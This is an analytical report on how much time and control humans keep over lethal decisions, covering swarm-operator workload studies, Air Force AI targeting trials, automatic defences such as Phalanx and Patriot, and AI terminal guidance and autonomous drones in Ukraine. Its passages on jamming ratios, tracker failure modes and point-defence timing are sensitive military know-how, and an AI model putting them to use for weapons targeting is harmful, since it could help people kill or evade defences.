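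Sensors recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, as well as the noise around them, and an algorithm estimated their workload every five seconds. It classed 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates, about 3 percent, as overload. The overloads came in clusters. On 16 November, while important visitors watched, 16 percent of the estimates in the first 35 minutes were overloads. The longest unbroken overload that day lasted three minutes and 35 seconds, while the commander tried to work out which vehicles were still active and which drones needed new batteries. A request for approval during those minutes would have reached a commander who was already overloaded.

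Both commanders had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week, so they probably did better than ordinary soldiers would. The eye tracker did not work with the headset, so the estimates of visual workload came from a model rather than measurements, and the noise meter failed during every shift. Team members in the field also helped the commander run the swarm by watching for accidents and changing the drones' batteries.

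The study's biggest limitation as evidence about approval is that its targets were printed tags, which stood in for enemies, civilians and bombs. When a vehicle's camera read a tag, software looked up what it represented and triggered the vehicle's response, so nobody had to decide whether a person was a fighter. Adams and colleagues measured how hard it is to give orders to a swarm, which is a different task from judging each attack the swarm might make.

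*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how another OFFSET team took its system, RISE, to the same exercise to find out whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles. Totals like these do not show how many drones one person can safely control. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) note that a universal limit is impractical because fan-out, the number of robots one operator can control at once, varies so widely with the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour.

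Hunt and colleagues also tested the effect of changing a swarm's size, as would happen if an enemy shot some drones down or reinforcements arrived. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour and rate the mental effort. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but people were less accurate when the swarm grew by eight or more than when it stayed the same size.

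Small reductions in swarm size felt like a relief, but the effort did not fully drop back. People tended to rate it at least as high as when the previous clip had also shown the smaller swarm, as if they were still tired from the larger one. The participants were members of the public working online, and Hunt and colleagues point out that software could do most of this monitoring. Still, the result suggests that an operator who can manage 20 drones may do worse if 12 of them arrive at once, for example when a colleague hands over a swarm during a fight.

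In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) think the human role must change as each person oversees more robots and the robots become more autonomous. They would replace "meaningful human control", which they think assumes micromanagement, with "meaningful human command". This is based on mission command, in which a commander sets the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired result, and trusts subordinates to decide how to achieve it. They concede that machines satisfy several principles of mission command only in some contexts.

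Command of this kind would allow a much larger fan-out, because the operator gives the swarm one order per mission instead of one per target. But an order to search a city block is very different from an order to search it and attack any mortar there. With the second order, the operator saves time by not looking at each target. That may be a reasonable trade in an empty desert, but it removes the approval step, so it cannot show that approval has become faster.

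### What the trials timed

Approval time runs from when a complete case reaches the person with authority to when that person says yes or no. Ideally, the measurement would also include when the person opened the case, to separate review time from time in the queue. The best-known American figures measure other things.

| Measurement | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result | Approval timed separately? |
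|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army exercises with Maven | No clock | No clock | About 20 people do the work of 2,000 | No |
| Daily air planning cycle | Guidance arrives | Missions begin | 72 hours, by design | No |
| Air Force trial, July 2025 | Software gets an identified target | Software recommends a weapon | Under 10 seconds | No |
| Air Force trial, September 2025 | Planners or software get a problem | A plan is ready | About 19 minutes for people, under one for software | No |
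| Air Force trial, May 2026 | A team starts on a task | Options are ready | 50 to 60 minutes for one, then five or six in that time | No |

The Maven figure is a headcount, so the smaller team could in principle take just as long over each target as the staff of 2003 did. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date the result to 2022, two years after a first experiment that did not go especially well. They also say that once a person approves a strike, Maven automatically passes the target data and firing orders to artillery units. Software therefore shortens the work both before and after approval. By Amdahl's law, if approval itself takes as long as before, it then makes up a larger share of the total time.

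The Air Force's figures come from a series of two-week trials in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the second trial, held in July 2025, companies built software to choose the best available weapon for a target that someone had already identified. The software took less than ten seconds, and two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). The software was about as accurate as people.

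With roughly 300 options for each problem, an officer who spent ten seconds on each option would need 50 minutes to review them all. In practice, the software or a junior colleague would have to choose the few that the officer sees. Faster software can therefore add to the approver's work unless it also narrows the choice.

In the third trial, that September, software drew up complete plans, such as a route for a bomber with refuelling and electronic support. Henley (2026) reported for the Air Force, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, that the tools took less than a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. The best tool's plans were workable 97 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the human plans. These times exclude the final decision, which people still made after the plan was ready. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the plans as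 "about 80% solutions", so a person might still need time to finish them.

The conditions did not favour the human planners. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), the organisers wanted them under stress, and gave them unfamiliar problems and about 20 pages of documents to absorb beforehand. The software got the same documents, but the company behind the best tool had first cleaned up all the data for it. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the effort, said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

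Drawing up plans is also just one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how to reach an executable plan. If all 13 took equally long, which they surely don't, cutting one from 19 minutes to 1 minute would make the whole process only about 8% faster. The human decision would remain a small part of the total time until software sped up most of the other steps too.

In May 2026, the Air Force linked three kinds of tool into one workflow. The software worked out what actions were possible against a target, matched weapons to them and built plans around the best matches. Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* quotes Captain Adam Sochia as saying that the team could now do a task five or six times in the 50 minutes to an hour it had taken to do once a week earlier.

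This is one participant's impression, and the team had also had an extra week of practice while the developers adjusted the software in response to the team's feedback. In July, DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reported that the data analysis was still under way. If Sochia is right, the time per task fell from about 55 minutes to ten. Adding a five-minute approval to each task would make the totals 60 and 15 minutes, so approval's share of the time would rise from a twelfth to a third.

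The faster pace would affect the approving officer more than these fractions suggest. Ohlund said that an air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber attack, and instead packages the options for a general. A general who spends five minutes on each package can decide on 12 an hour. That general could have kept up with 11 teams like Sochia's at the old pace, but only two at the new pace.

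Sensor-to-strike times from Ukraine would be valuable because they come from a war, where an error or a delay has real consequences. Ukrainian forces use Delta, a system that, like Maven, gathers intelligence from many sources and helps people choose targets. A sensor-to-strike time runs from when a sensor detects a target to when a weapon hits it. It includes any time spent on approval but does not show how much. A three-minute total could be two minutes of thought and one of flight, or one minute of thought and two of flight.

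With FPV drones, the time spent on human approval is hard to define. A pilot who controls the drone for the whole flight may decide early to attack a vehicle, look again as the picture gets clearer, and turn away at the last second. Because the pilot makes these judgments while flying, removing them would not necessarily shorten the flight.

The Air Force may already have better data on its own crews. In a later trial, the Air Force Research Laboratory used software to compare runs with and without the companies' tools in real time, and showed crews how each run had gone. The scenarios included changes to the rules of engagement partway through, which should affect how long a decision takes. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the tools can significantly speed up the kill chain, but gives no times for any part of it.

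## Defences that fire without waiting for approval

Nobody can spend five minutes approving a shot at a missile that will hit in 30 seconds, so decades ago navies and armies built defences with an automatic mode. A person chooses the mode and its limits but doesn't approve each shot, an arrangement known as having a human "on the loop".

### How many seconds a person has

The time for a decision depends on where the defenders detect the threat, where they have to fire, and how fast the threat covers the distance between:

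spare time = (detection range − firing range) / speed − human decision time

Houthi cruise missiles fly at around 1,100 km/h, or 306 metres a second (Tollast, 2024, *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*). The curve of the Earth hides missiles that skim the sea, so a radar 20 metres above the water cannot detect one flying at five metres until it is about 28 km away. Phalanx, the US Navy's last-ditch gun, ranks threats at about 9.1 km and opens fire at 3.6 km in automatic mode (NavWeaps, *Description for Phalanx*).

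The table assumes that a person needs ten seconds to look at a track, judge it and press a button. The ranges and speed for the small attack drone are also assumptions.

| Threat | Detected at | Fire at | Speed | Time before firing | Left after a ten-second decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise missile at the radar horizon | 28 km | 3.6 km | 306 m/s | 80 s | 70 s |
| Cruise missile when Phalanx ranks it | 9.1 km | 3.6 km | 306 m/s | 18 s | 8 s |
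| Missile at twice the speed of sound | 9.1 km | 3.6 km | 686 m/s | 8 s | −2 s |
| Small drone, spotted early | 1 km | 200 m | 28 m/s | 29 s | 19 s |
| Small drone, spotted late | 400 m | 200 m | 28 m/s | 7 s | −3 s |

An alert person could therefore approve a shot at one ordinary cruise missile, even at short range, but would run out of time against several at once. Approving shots at six missiles arriving together would take a minute, and only 18 seconds would be available. If ten drones appeared at 1 km, the operator could approve shots at only two of them in time.

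The table also omits the defence's own reaction time. In *Missile Defense Problem*, Boord and Hoffman give an example in which the system takes ten seconds to react, while a missile at the speed of sound travels 3.43 km. A delay that long would use up all eight seconds in the second row. Better sensors can recover some of this time. In *Defense Acquisitions* (2000), congressional auditors at GAO called extra reaction time the key to defeating future cruise missiles, and they wanted ships to detect them sooner.

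### How the Phalanx gun works

Phalanx, in service since 1980, is a 20-millimetre Gatling gun with its own search and tracking radars. A computer determines which detected objects are threats, aims, fires, checks whether the target is destroyed, and stops firing. General Dynamics' brochure *PHALANX Close In Weapon System* (2024) describes the whole sequence as "completely autonomous".

In manual mode, the computer still identifies the threat and recommends firing, but an operator has to fire the gun. In automatic mode, the gun fires without waiting for the operator. The operator sits at a panel near the gun or in the ship's combat information centre, and can use a manual override to make the gun drop a target.

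People make most of the decision earlier, when they choose the weapon's mode and set what navies call doctrine, the standing rules about what a weapon may engage and when. In the 1993 article *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats*, Ousborne argued that crews near a hostile coast should manage their weapons through such rules instead of trying to react to each threat as it came. When Phalanx is linked to the ship's command system, that system controls the gun's mode and doctrine, according to FAS.

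The override is of limited use because a cruise missile covers the last 3.6 km to the ship in about 12 seconds. An operator who takes ten seconds to recognise a mistake has two left to correct it, and the gun has probably fired by then. Supervision works better before a track comes within range. At its highest rate of fire, the gun also empties its 1,550-round magazine in about 21 seconds.

Horowitz counts two human judgments here too. A commander authorises the gun's use to protect the ship, and an operator switches it to automatic when there are more threats than a person can handle.

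In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx gun against a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile, according to Lendon's CNN report *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*. At 1,100 km/h, the missile was about five seconds from impact. US destroyers had stopped earlier Houthi missiles at eight miles or more, according to The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*. Eight miles gives a crew about 40 seconds, so a ship can keep human approval for its outer defences and still need an automatic gun for missiles that get through.

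### Guns and interceptors against drones

The US Army took Phalanx ashore in 2005 to protect its bases in Iraq from rockets and mortars. According to NavWeaps, the land version, C-RAM, uses radars to detect an incoming round and strobe lights to warn people to take cover, and the system itself authorises the gun to fire. Its bullets explode in the air if they miss, because solid ones would fall on soldiers or civilians.

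Counter-drone guns follow much the same sequence, and the operator may either decide when to fire or switch to a mode in which the gun fires by itself. Interceptor drones, which ram other drones or explode beside them, usually rely more on a person. In Ukraine, a pilot typically flies the interceptor towards its target, and software on some models steers the last stretch. Those models would count as semi-autonomous under US definitions. American base defences can be more autonomous than this without senior review, under the exemption for supervised weapons that engage only equipment. Neither country publishes the settings its crews use in combat, so a manufacturer's claim that a gun can fire by itself is poor evidence of how often it does.

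Over the past year, the Pentagon has been making it easier to get such weapons and use them at home. Guidance that Defense Secretary Hegseth signed in December 2025 gave service chiefs and base commanders more flexibility against drones over US territory, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. A second memo, released on 2 October 2026, aims to speed up approvals, including slow radio-frequency permissions and safety reviews, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). The memo also orders a single process for approving connections to military networks, which should take days or weeks instead of months for tested systems.

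The corrected version of 5 November tells officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. Completed legal reviews now go to the general counsel through the task force's legal adviser, according to Vincent.

As Vincent describes them, the two memos don't change who or what decides to fire, but they could affect automatic fire indirectly. A safety official who wants another month of tests on a gun's automatic mode now has to record that month as a risk, while an official who approves the gun at once has no such entry to make. Whether this leads to hasty approvals will depend on how the task force treats the reports.

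### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army missile system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it cannot fire until an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where there are many more aircraft to confuse with missiles. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews then used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and afterwards the Army became very confident in it and changed its guidance. Hawley, an Army psychologist, warned of the dangers in a 1992 paper, but says the developers he spoke to were not persuaded.

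On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles. Their screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply, and fired in self-defence.

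The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found many causes. Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The jet's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. The battery couldn't try a second, unencrypted code that every coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and knew little about what else was in the sky.

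The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry put the decision time at about one minute, and thought Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments, such as the first alarm and the last point at which the crew could fire. The inquiry's figure deserves more weight because its members had the witness statements, while Hawley mentions his only in passing. A minute would have been enough for a second look if the crew had been trained to take one.

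*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement. In the British account, the crew launched the missile themselves. But almost everything they knew when they decided to fire came from the machine's classification.

Commanders then tried to add a human check by leaving Patriot in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone brought a launcher back to ready. Later in the campaign, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. Hawley recounts that an officer at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order caused the first available launcher to fire. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic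 missile, and the pilot, Nathan White, was killed.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight, which Hawley considered unfair hindsight. White's father, a former combat pilot, did not blame the operators either, according to a Washington Post report by Thomas Ricks in the AI Incident Database.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of Pentagon advisers, judged that Patriot had destroyed eight of the nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and probably the ninth. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same skies, and Patriot wrongly shot down two aircraft. That is a low error rate, about one in 20,000 sorties, but because there were so few real missiles, the two errors made up 18 percent of the 11 American engagements. An automatic weapon can identify almost every object correctly and still have friendly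 aircraft make up a large share of what it shoots at, if nearly everything it detects is friendly.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved the shot. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because crews facing a ballistic missile often have too little time to ask permission. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the rule was never tested against one.

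The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, supported by new software, displays and training. The Army admitted in a briefing that its officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and lost some of the skills needed to follow aircraft, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Army later added oversight to the firing decision and taught crews to question the Patriot system's classifications. It also tested a new coordination centre at battalion headquarters to give the people who decide whether to fire a fuller picture of the airspace.

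These changes had limited effect. In a 2006 trial of the new software, Hawley and colleagues again saw friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003 and found that many training problems had returned. By 2017 the Air Force still controlled Patriot's shots, but the Army had not substantially lengthened its training. Hawley concluded that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever the rules require.

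### When the people were wrong

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The crew were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter. The ship's combat system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them, and the captain authorised the launch.

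On the Vincennes, a person approved the decision to fire, and the crew had correct data and more time than the Patriot crew, since the airliner was in the air for about seven minutes. The case suggests that a person's approval is not enough to prevent this kind of error. The captain might have had good reason to fear waiting, because missiles had hit the USS Stark a year earlier and killed 37 sailors. An automatic system might not have spared the Airbus either, because its rules might also have treated an unidentified aircraft heading for the ship as a threat. Hawley complains that the human-factors documents for Patriot never mentioned the Vincennes, although researchers had discussed the case widely.

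### Do the same reasons cover attack drones?

Hawley still thinks near-autonomous fire is clearly necessary against a mass missile attack, which could overwhelm operators who tried to control every shot. Most governments seem to tolerate automatic defences for similar reasons. The targets are mostly objects, the area is small, the threat looks unlike anything else nearby, and the defenders could die if they wait. Attack drones that hunt vehicles or people fit these conditions much less well.

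A cruise missile has nobody inside, so destroying the wrong one is unlikely to kill anyone. Phalanx, however, can also engage aircraft, helicopters and fast boats, which may have people aboard. A drone that hunts tanks attacks their crews as well as the equipment, and if its software mistakes a bus for a military truck, it kills the passengers. A drone that hunts people targets them directly. C-RAM was supposed to attack both objects and people, by shooting down a mortar round and also sending an armed drone to kill whoever had fired it. The round in the air is certainly a threat, but the people at the launch site a few minutes later may not be the ones who fired it.

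Phalanx opens fire within 3.6 km of its ship, an area of about 41 square kilometres. Loitering munitions for use against people have ranges of five to 50 km, so the area they can reach is between two and 190 times as large. A commander can restrict the munition to a smaller box, which in an empty desert might be nearly as safe as open sea. In a town, people keep moving in and out of the box after launch, and no crew is there to notice.

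Few harmless things fly at 1,100 km/h just above the waves towards a warship. But the Tornado matched Patriot's criteria for a missile, so how distinctive a signature is depends on the surrounding traffic. Both armies in Ukraine use T-72 tanks, and a drone that recognises the model cannot tell from its shape alone which side it belongs to. People are even harder to classify, because a fighter may be wounded or surrendering, and a farmer may be carrying something that looks like a rifle. The arithmetic of 2003 also applies here. If a drone passes thousands of civilians for every fighter, even a very low error rate could mean that many of its victims are civilians. Horowitz's rule of thumb is that autonomy is easier to justify the "cleaner" the battlefield is.

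The case for speed is also weaker in attack than in defence. Sailors may die within seconds if a ship's gun can't fire until someone approves. Delaying a drone strike on a supply truck may let the truck get away, which is a real military loss but seldom puts the drone's own side in immediate danger. A rocket launcher about to fire on friendly troops is a harder case, because delay then does lead to deaths. But a loitering munition can often circle long enough for a person to look at the target and approve or refuse the strike, provided the radio link still works.

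## What happens when the radio link is jammed

In Ukraine, the radio link often fails in the last few hundred metres of a drone's flight. The pilot of an FPV drone needs the video signal to see the target and the command signal to steer the drone or turn it away. Both armies therefore want drones that can finish an attack after losing these signals.

Software that flies the last 500 metres makes a drone more likely to reach its target. It saves little time, because the drone flies about as fast as it would under a pilot and somebody has usually chosen the target by then. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* puts resistance to electronic warfare first among the advantages of AI weapons. Electronic warfare here mostly means jamming, in which a transmitter drowns out the enemy's signals with stronger ones on the same frequencies.

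Ukraine also has reasons besides jamming to pursue autonomy. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, interviewed dozens of officials and manufacturers for the March 2025 CSIS report *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Ukrainian officials repeatedly told CSIS that their central aim was to get soldiers out of direct combat, because Russia has many more soldiers.

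### Why the link fails near the target

A drone can follow its pilot's commands only if they are strong enough compared with the jamming. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so at the drone

jamming / commands = (jammer's power / pilot's power) × (distance to pilot / distance to jammer)²

If the pilot sits 8 km from an enemy truck carrying a jammer as powerful as the pilot's transmitter, a drone flying toward the truck receives both signals equally strongly at the halfway point. At 100 metres from the truck, the jamming is more than 6,000 times as strong as the commands. Pilots can partly offset this by hopping between frequencies, but the jammer's advantage roughly quadruples each time the drone halves its remaining distance.

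The video travels the other way, from the drone to the pilot. Near the end of the flight, the drone and the truck carrying the jammer are about equally far from the pilot's receiver, so neither signal has an advantage from distance. But a jammer on a truck can draw on much more power than a small drone's transmitter, and the pilot cannot easily point an antenna at the drone without also pointing it at the truck.

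Trees and buildings can break the link even without a jammer, though the curve of the Earth would rarely matter at 8 km over flat ground. Suppose a row of ten-metre trees stands 200 metres in front of the truck. A drone descending at five degrees drops out of the pilot's line of sight about 115 metres before it hits. At 20 metres a second, the pilot has no reliable picture for almost six seconds before impact. Ukrainian units can use a second FPV drone as a relay, which keeps a line of sight over the trees if it flies high enough, but a relay is less help against a jammer on the truck itself.

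### How terminal guidance works

The operator first brings the drone within camera range of the target. Recognition software may then draw a box around anything it classes as, say, a vehicle. According to CSIS, this software worked at about one kilometre on average in combat, up from 300 metres in earlier versions, and at up to two kilometres in ideal conditions. Radio Svoboda's *Знайшов – уразив* (2026) quotes a speaker delighted that the AI could spot a target a kilometre away and put a square on it when the operator might not even see it.

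When the operator picks a target on the screen, the software locks on by storing the patch of the image that contains it. In the next frame, it searches near the patch's expected position for the best match. It then updates the stored patch, because the target looks larger as the drone approaches and may turn. The autopilot uses the target's position in the picture to work out which way to steer, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

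In a 2024 demonstration, the head of the Ukrainian company Vyriy rode a motorcycle down a dirt path while a drone locked onto him and followed, according to a New York Times report in the NZ Herald.

Updating the patch can also introduce errors. If smoke or a branch hides part of a vehicle, the software may store some of the background with it and, a few frames later, track the background instead. Something like this may have happened to a Russian Lancet-3 loitering munition in footage from January 2024. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes the munition locking onto an armoured vehicle, then swerving at the last minute and hitting a pile of debris.

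If the link drops after lock-on, the software can still guide the drone because it needs only the drone's own camera. It covers the final 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*. At 20 metres a second, that takes five to 50 seconds.

### What the operator still decides

The operator has chosen the individual target, so the drone would count as semi-autonomous under US policy. The operator has also chosen when to lock on and may have looked at what was nearby.

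Once the link is lost, the operator can no longer abort the attack. It continues even if a bus pulls up beside the targeted truck, the soldiers around it raise their hands, or the software starts tracking the wrong object. The operator may not see what the drone hit and may have to send another drone to find out.

CSIS reports that Ukrainian operators can override the software. An override needs a working link, but terminal guidance is most useful when the link is lost. Better recognition software can therefore reduce human control, because an operator who locks on from twice as far away may be unable to intervene for twice as long. A person can walk about 70 metres in 50 seconds, far enough to reach the target.

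Terminal guidance takes away an FPV pilot's ability to recall the weapon. This is a smaller loss than it may sound, since artillery crews have never been able to recall a shell.

The software's response to losing its lock on the target matters more. One drone might break off and crash in a field, while another might search for a new vehicle and so become an autonomous weapon. Both could use the same camera and computer, so an investigator might need the code to tell them apart.

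### How much it improves the hit rate

The best-known figures come from CSIS. Drones that a person steered all the way successfully engaged their targets about 10 to 20 percent of the time, compared with about 70 to 80 percent for drones that could navigate the last stretch themselves. With the self-navigating drones, units needed one or two per target instead of eight or nine.

These numbers are roughly consistent. If each drone has a 10 to 20 percent chance of success, a unit needs five to ten drones on average for one success. At 70 to 80 percent, it needs about 1.3. CSIS also describes the improvement as three to four times, but that fits only the smallest increases its ranges allow, since going from 10 to 80 percent would be an eightfold increase.

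The figures are now 21 months old, and both jammers and drones change quickly in this war. CSIS relied on interviews, including with manufacturers, who have a reason to quote good results. It did not run a trial comparing similar crews attacking similar targets with and without the software. CSIS also cautions that the precision was not very high, and that Ukrainian forces expected a hit within a "reasonable radius" rather than on a specific point. A successful engagement in this sense does not show that the operator chose the right target.

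Still, an army under heavy jamming would find it hard to refuse even half the reported gain. The software also makes crews easier to train. According to CSIS, training can take as little as 30 minutes to a day, so some of the people who now choose targets probably have much less flying experience than earlier pilots had.

In 2024, Ukraine built nearly two million drones and began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced ones, equal to about half a percent of that total. Around the turn of 2026, drones under full human control were still far more common and caused most battlefield wounds, according to *Ukranian Drones*, a war report reposted online.

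### The fibre-optic alternative

Both armies also avoid jamming without giving up human control by connecting the drone to its pilot with a thin glass fibre. The fibre unwinds from a spool on the drone as it flies, and light in the fibre carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone. A radio jammer cannot interfere with this link, and the drone emits no radio signal that could reveal it. The pilot keeps a clear picture behind trees and down to the ground, and can turn the drone away in the last second.

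Ordinary telecom fibre, a quarter of a millimetre thick with its coating, weighs around 70 grams per kilometre. Twenty kilometres of it weighs 1.4 kg, nearly half the load of a drone that can lift 3 kg, and the spool adds more. Units therefore have to carry less explosive to fly farther. The fibre's length also limits the whole flight path, including detours. A drone with 20 km of fibre cannot reach a target 18 km away if a detour around a defended village adds 3 km.

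The fibre can also snag and break on the branches, power lines and ruins it settles over behind the drone, and passing vehicles or shellfire can cut it. A drone that circles may get tangled in its own fibre or another drone's. An enemy who finds an intact fibre may be able to follow it back towards the pilot.

Armies have accepted these drawbacks on a large scale. Russia and Ukraine both struggled to make machine learning work at the front in 2024 and early 2025, and turned to mass use of fibre-optic drones instead, according to the Institute for the Study of War. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s First 3 Months Under the New Defense Leadership* (2026) reported that the new leadership announced record purchases of these drones in spring 2026.

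A drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable has no radio link to jam, so jamming is a weak reason to remove the human from strikes within the cable's reach. But each of these drones still needs a pilot's full attention, whereas one person can supervise a swarm. The pilot also has to work within a cable's length of the target, and drone pilots have become prime targets themselves in Ukraine. An army short of soldiers might want drones that select their own targets even without jamming.

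### Long-range strikes without a pilot

Fibre is no use for attacks hundreds of kilometres inside Russia or Ukraine. Long-range drones have traditionally used satellite navigation to reach coordinates that planners entered before launch, but an enemy can jam or fake satellite signals too. An alternative is to load pictures of the terrain onto the drone, which compares them with the images from its camera.

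Navigating by terrain predates modern AI. American Tomahawk cruise missiles used a form of it in the 1980s (Molfar Intelligence Institute, *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, 2026). Some of Ukraine's long-range drones reportedly use it too (Long War Journal, *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition*, 2025).

Navigation of this kind replaces the pilot, but people can still choose the target. Planners might pick a particular storage tank at a refinery and have the drone find its way there from pictures. If they pick only the refinery, the software has to choose what to hit there. People may call both strikes autonomous, which makes the reports hard to compare. CSIS also found that Ukrainian forces often use "autonomous" for anything unmanned. In December 2024 they attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry,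 but people steered the machines remotely.

### Drones that may have selected their own targets

The evidence that either side has let software select targets varies widely in quality. Wreckage can show what a drone carried, and sometimes what its software could do, but it seldom shows what happened in a particular attack. Officials may know what happened, but they also have reasons to accuse an enemy or reassure an ally. Manufacturers have a commercial interest in what they say about their products.

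| Case | Main evidence | Did software select the target? |
|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | UN panel's report, which the maker disputes | Unproven |
| Ten Ukrainian quadcopters, 2024 | A drone maker's claim | Possible, but weakly supported |
| Russian V2U, 2025 | Wreckage and Ukrainian intelligence | It may be able to |
| Russian Shahed with an AI module, 2025 | Wreckage | Unclear, since it also had a radio link |
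| Ukrainian Hornet, June 2026 | An opinion column | Not shown |
| Ukrainian tests in Crimea, by July 2026 | Former defence minister's statement | Probably |
| Russian Molniya, July 2026 | Wreckage and code, as Ukrainian officials describe them | Probably, at a site people had chosen |

The Libyan case became famous because of a few lines in the UN panel's 2021 report. The panel wrote that retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar had been "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones or by autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2. It also said that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to the operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find". The first statement also covers piloted drones, and "remotely engaged" could suggest that a person was controlling the weapons. The second describes only how the weapons were programmed. Neither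 identifies an attack in which a Kargu-2 selected a person by itself, and the panel did not report that one had killed anybody that way. STM's denial doesn't establish that no such attack happened, because the company had advertised an autonomous mode.

The claim about Ukraine's 2024 test is more specific but is supported by even less evidence. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist that ten quadcopters had gone to the front with a "Terminator mode" switched on, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. They were to attack whatever they found in a set area. The test took place near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026).

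Kokhanovskyy had no video of the attacks. Piloted drones that flew over afterwards found a couple of dead Russian soldiers, which led to the conclusion that the quadcopters had killed them. Chasiv Yar was one of the most fiercely contested towns on the front, so something else could have killed the soldiers. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said. If the account is true, the quadcopters had no apparent way to spare a wounded soldier or a civilian.

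The evidence that the Hornet attacks without human approval is weaker still. *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, reports that Hornet drones hit supply routes "without human intervention" in June 2026. It also says they are programmed to lock onto targets, which would equally fit ordinary terminal guidance with an operator choosing each vehicle.

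### Russian drones and the deaths in Zaporizhzhia

Russia has reportedly flown V2U drones in groups of two to about six. Ukrainian military intelligence has examined the V2U and says it can use AI to search for and select targets. Long War Journal lists an American Nvidia Jetson Orin computer on a Chinese circuit board, and a downward-facing laser sensor that may help the drone follow the terrain. This equipment makes the claim plausible, but a drone could use all of it just to navigate.

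A drone's onboard computer alone is weak evidence that it flies without an operator. Litnarovych (2025) reported in *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI‑Powered Shahed‑136 Drone* that a Russian Shahed found in June 2025 had a camera and the same Nvidia module, but also a radio modem that let an operator fly it by hand from up to 150 km away.

The best-documented case is from the south-eastern Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. On 6 July 2026, a Molniya, a small Russian drone that resembles a model aeroplane, exploded near a gas station and killed three people. Ukrainian officials and experts told Kramer (2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*) that operators had programmed it to fly to the station. There, it selected its exact target by itself, most likely propane tanks. Bondar told Kramer that these would be the first documented civilian deaths from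 a Russian drone with such a system.

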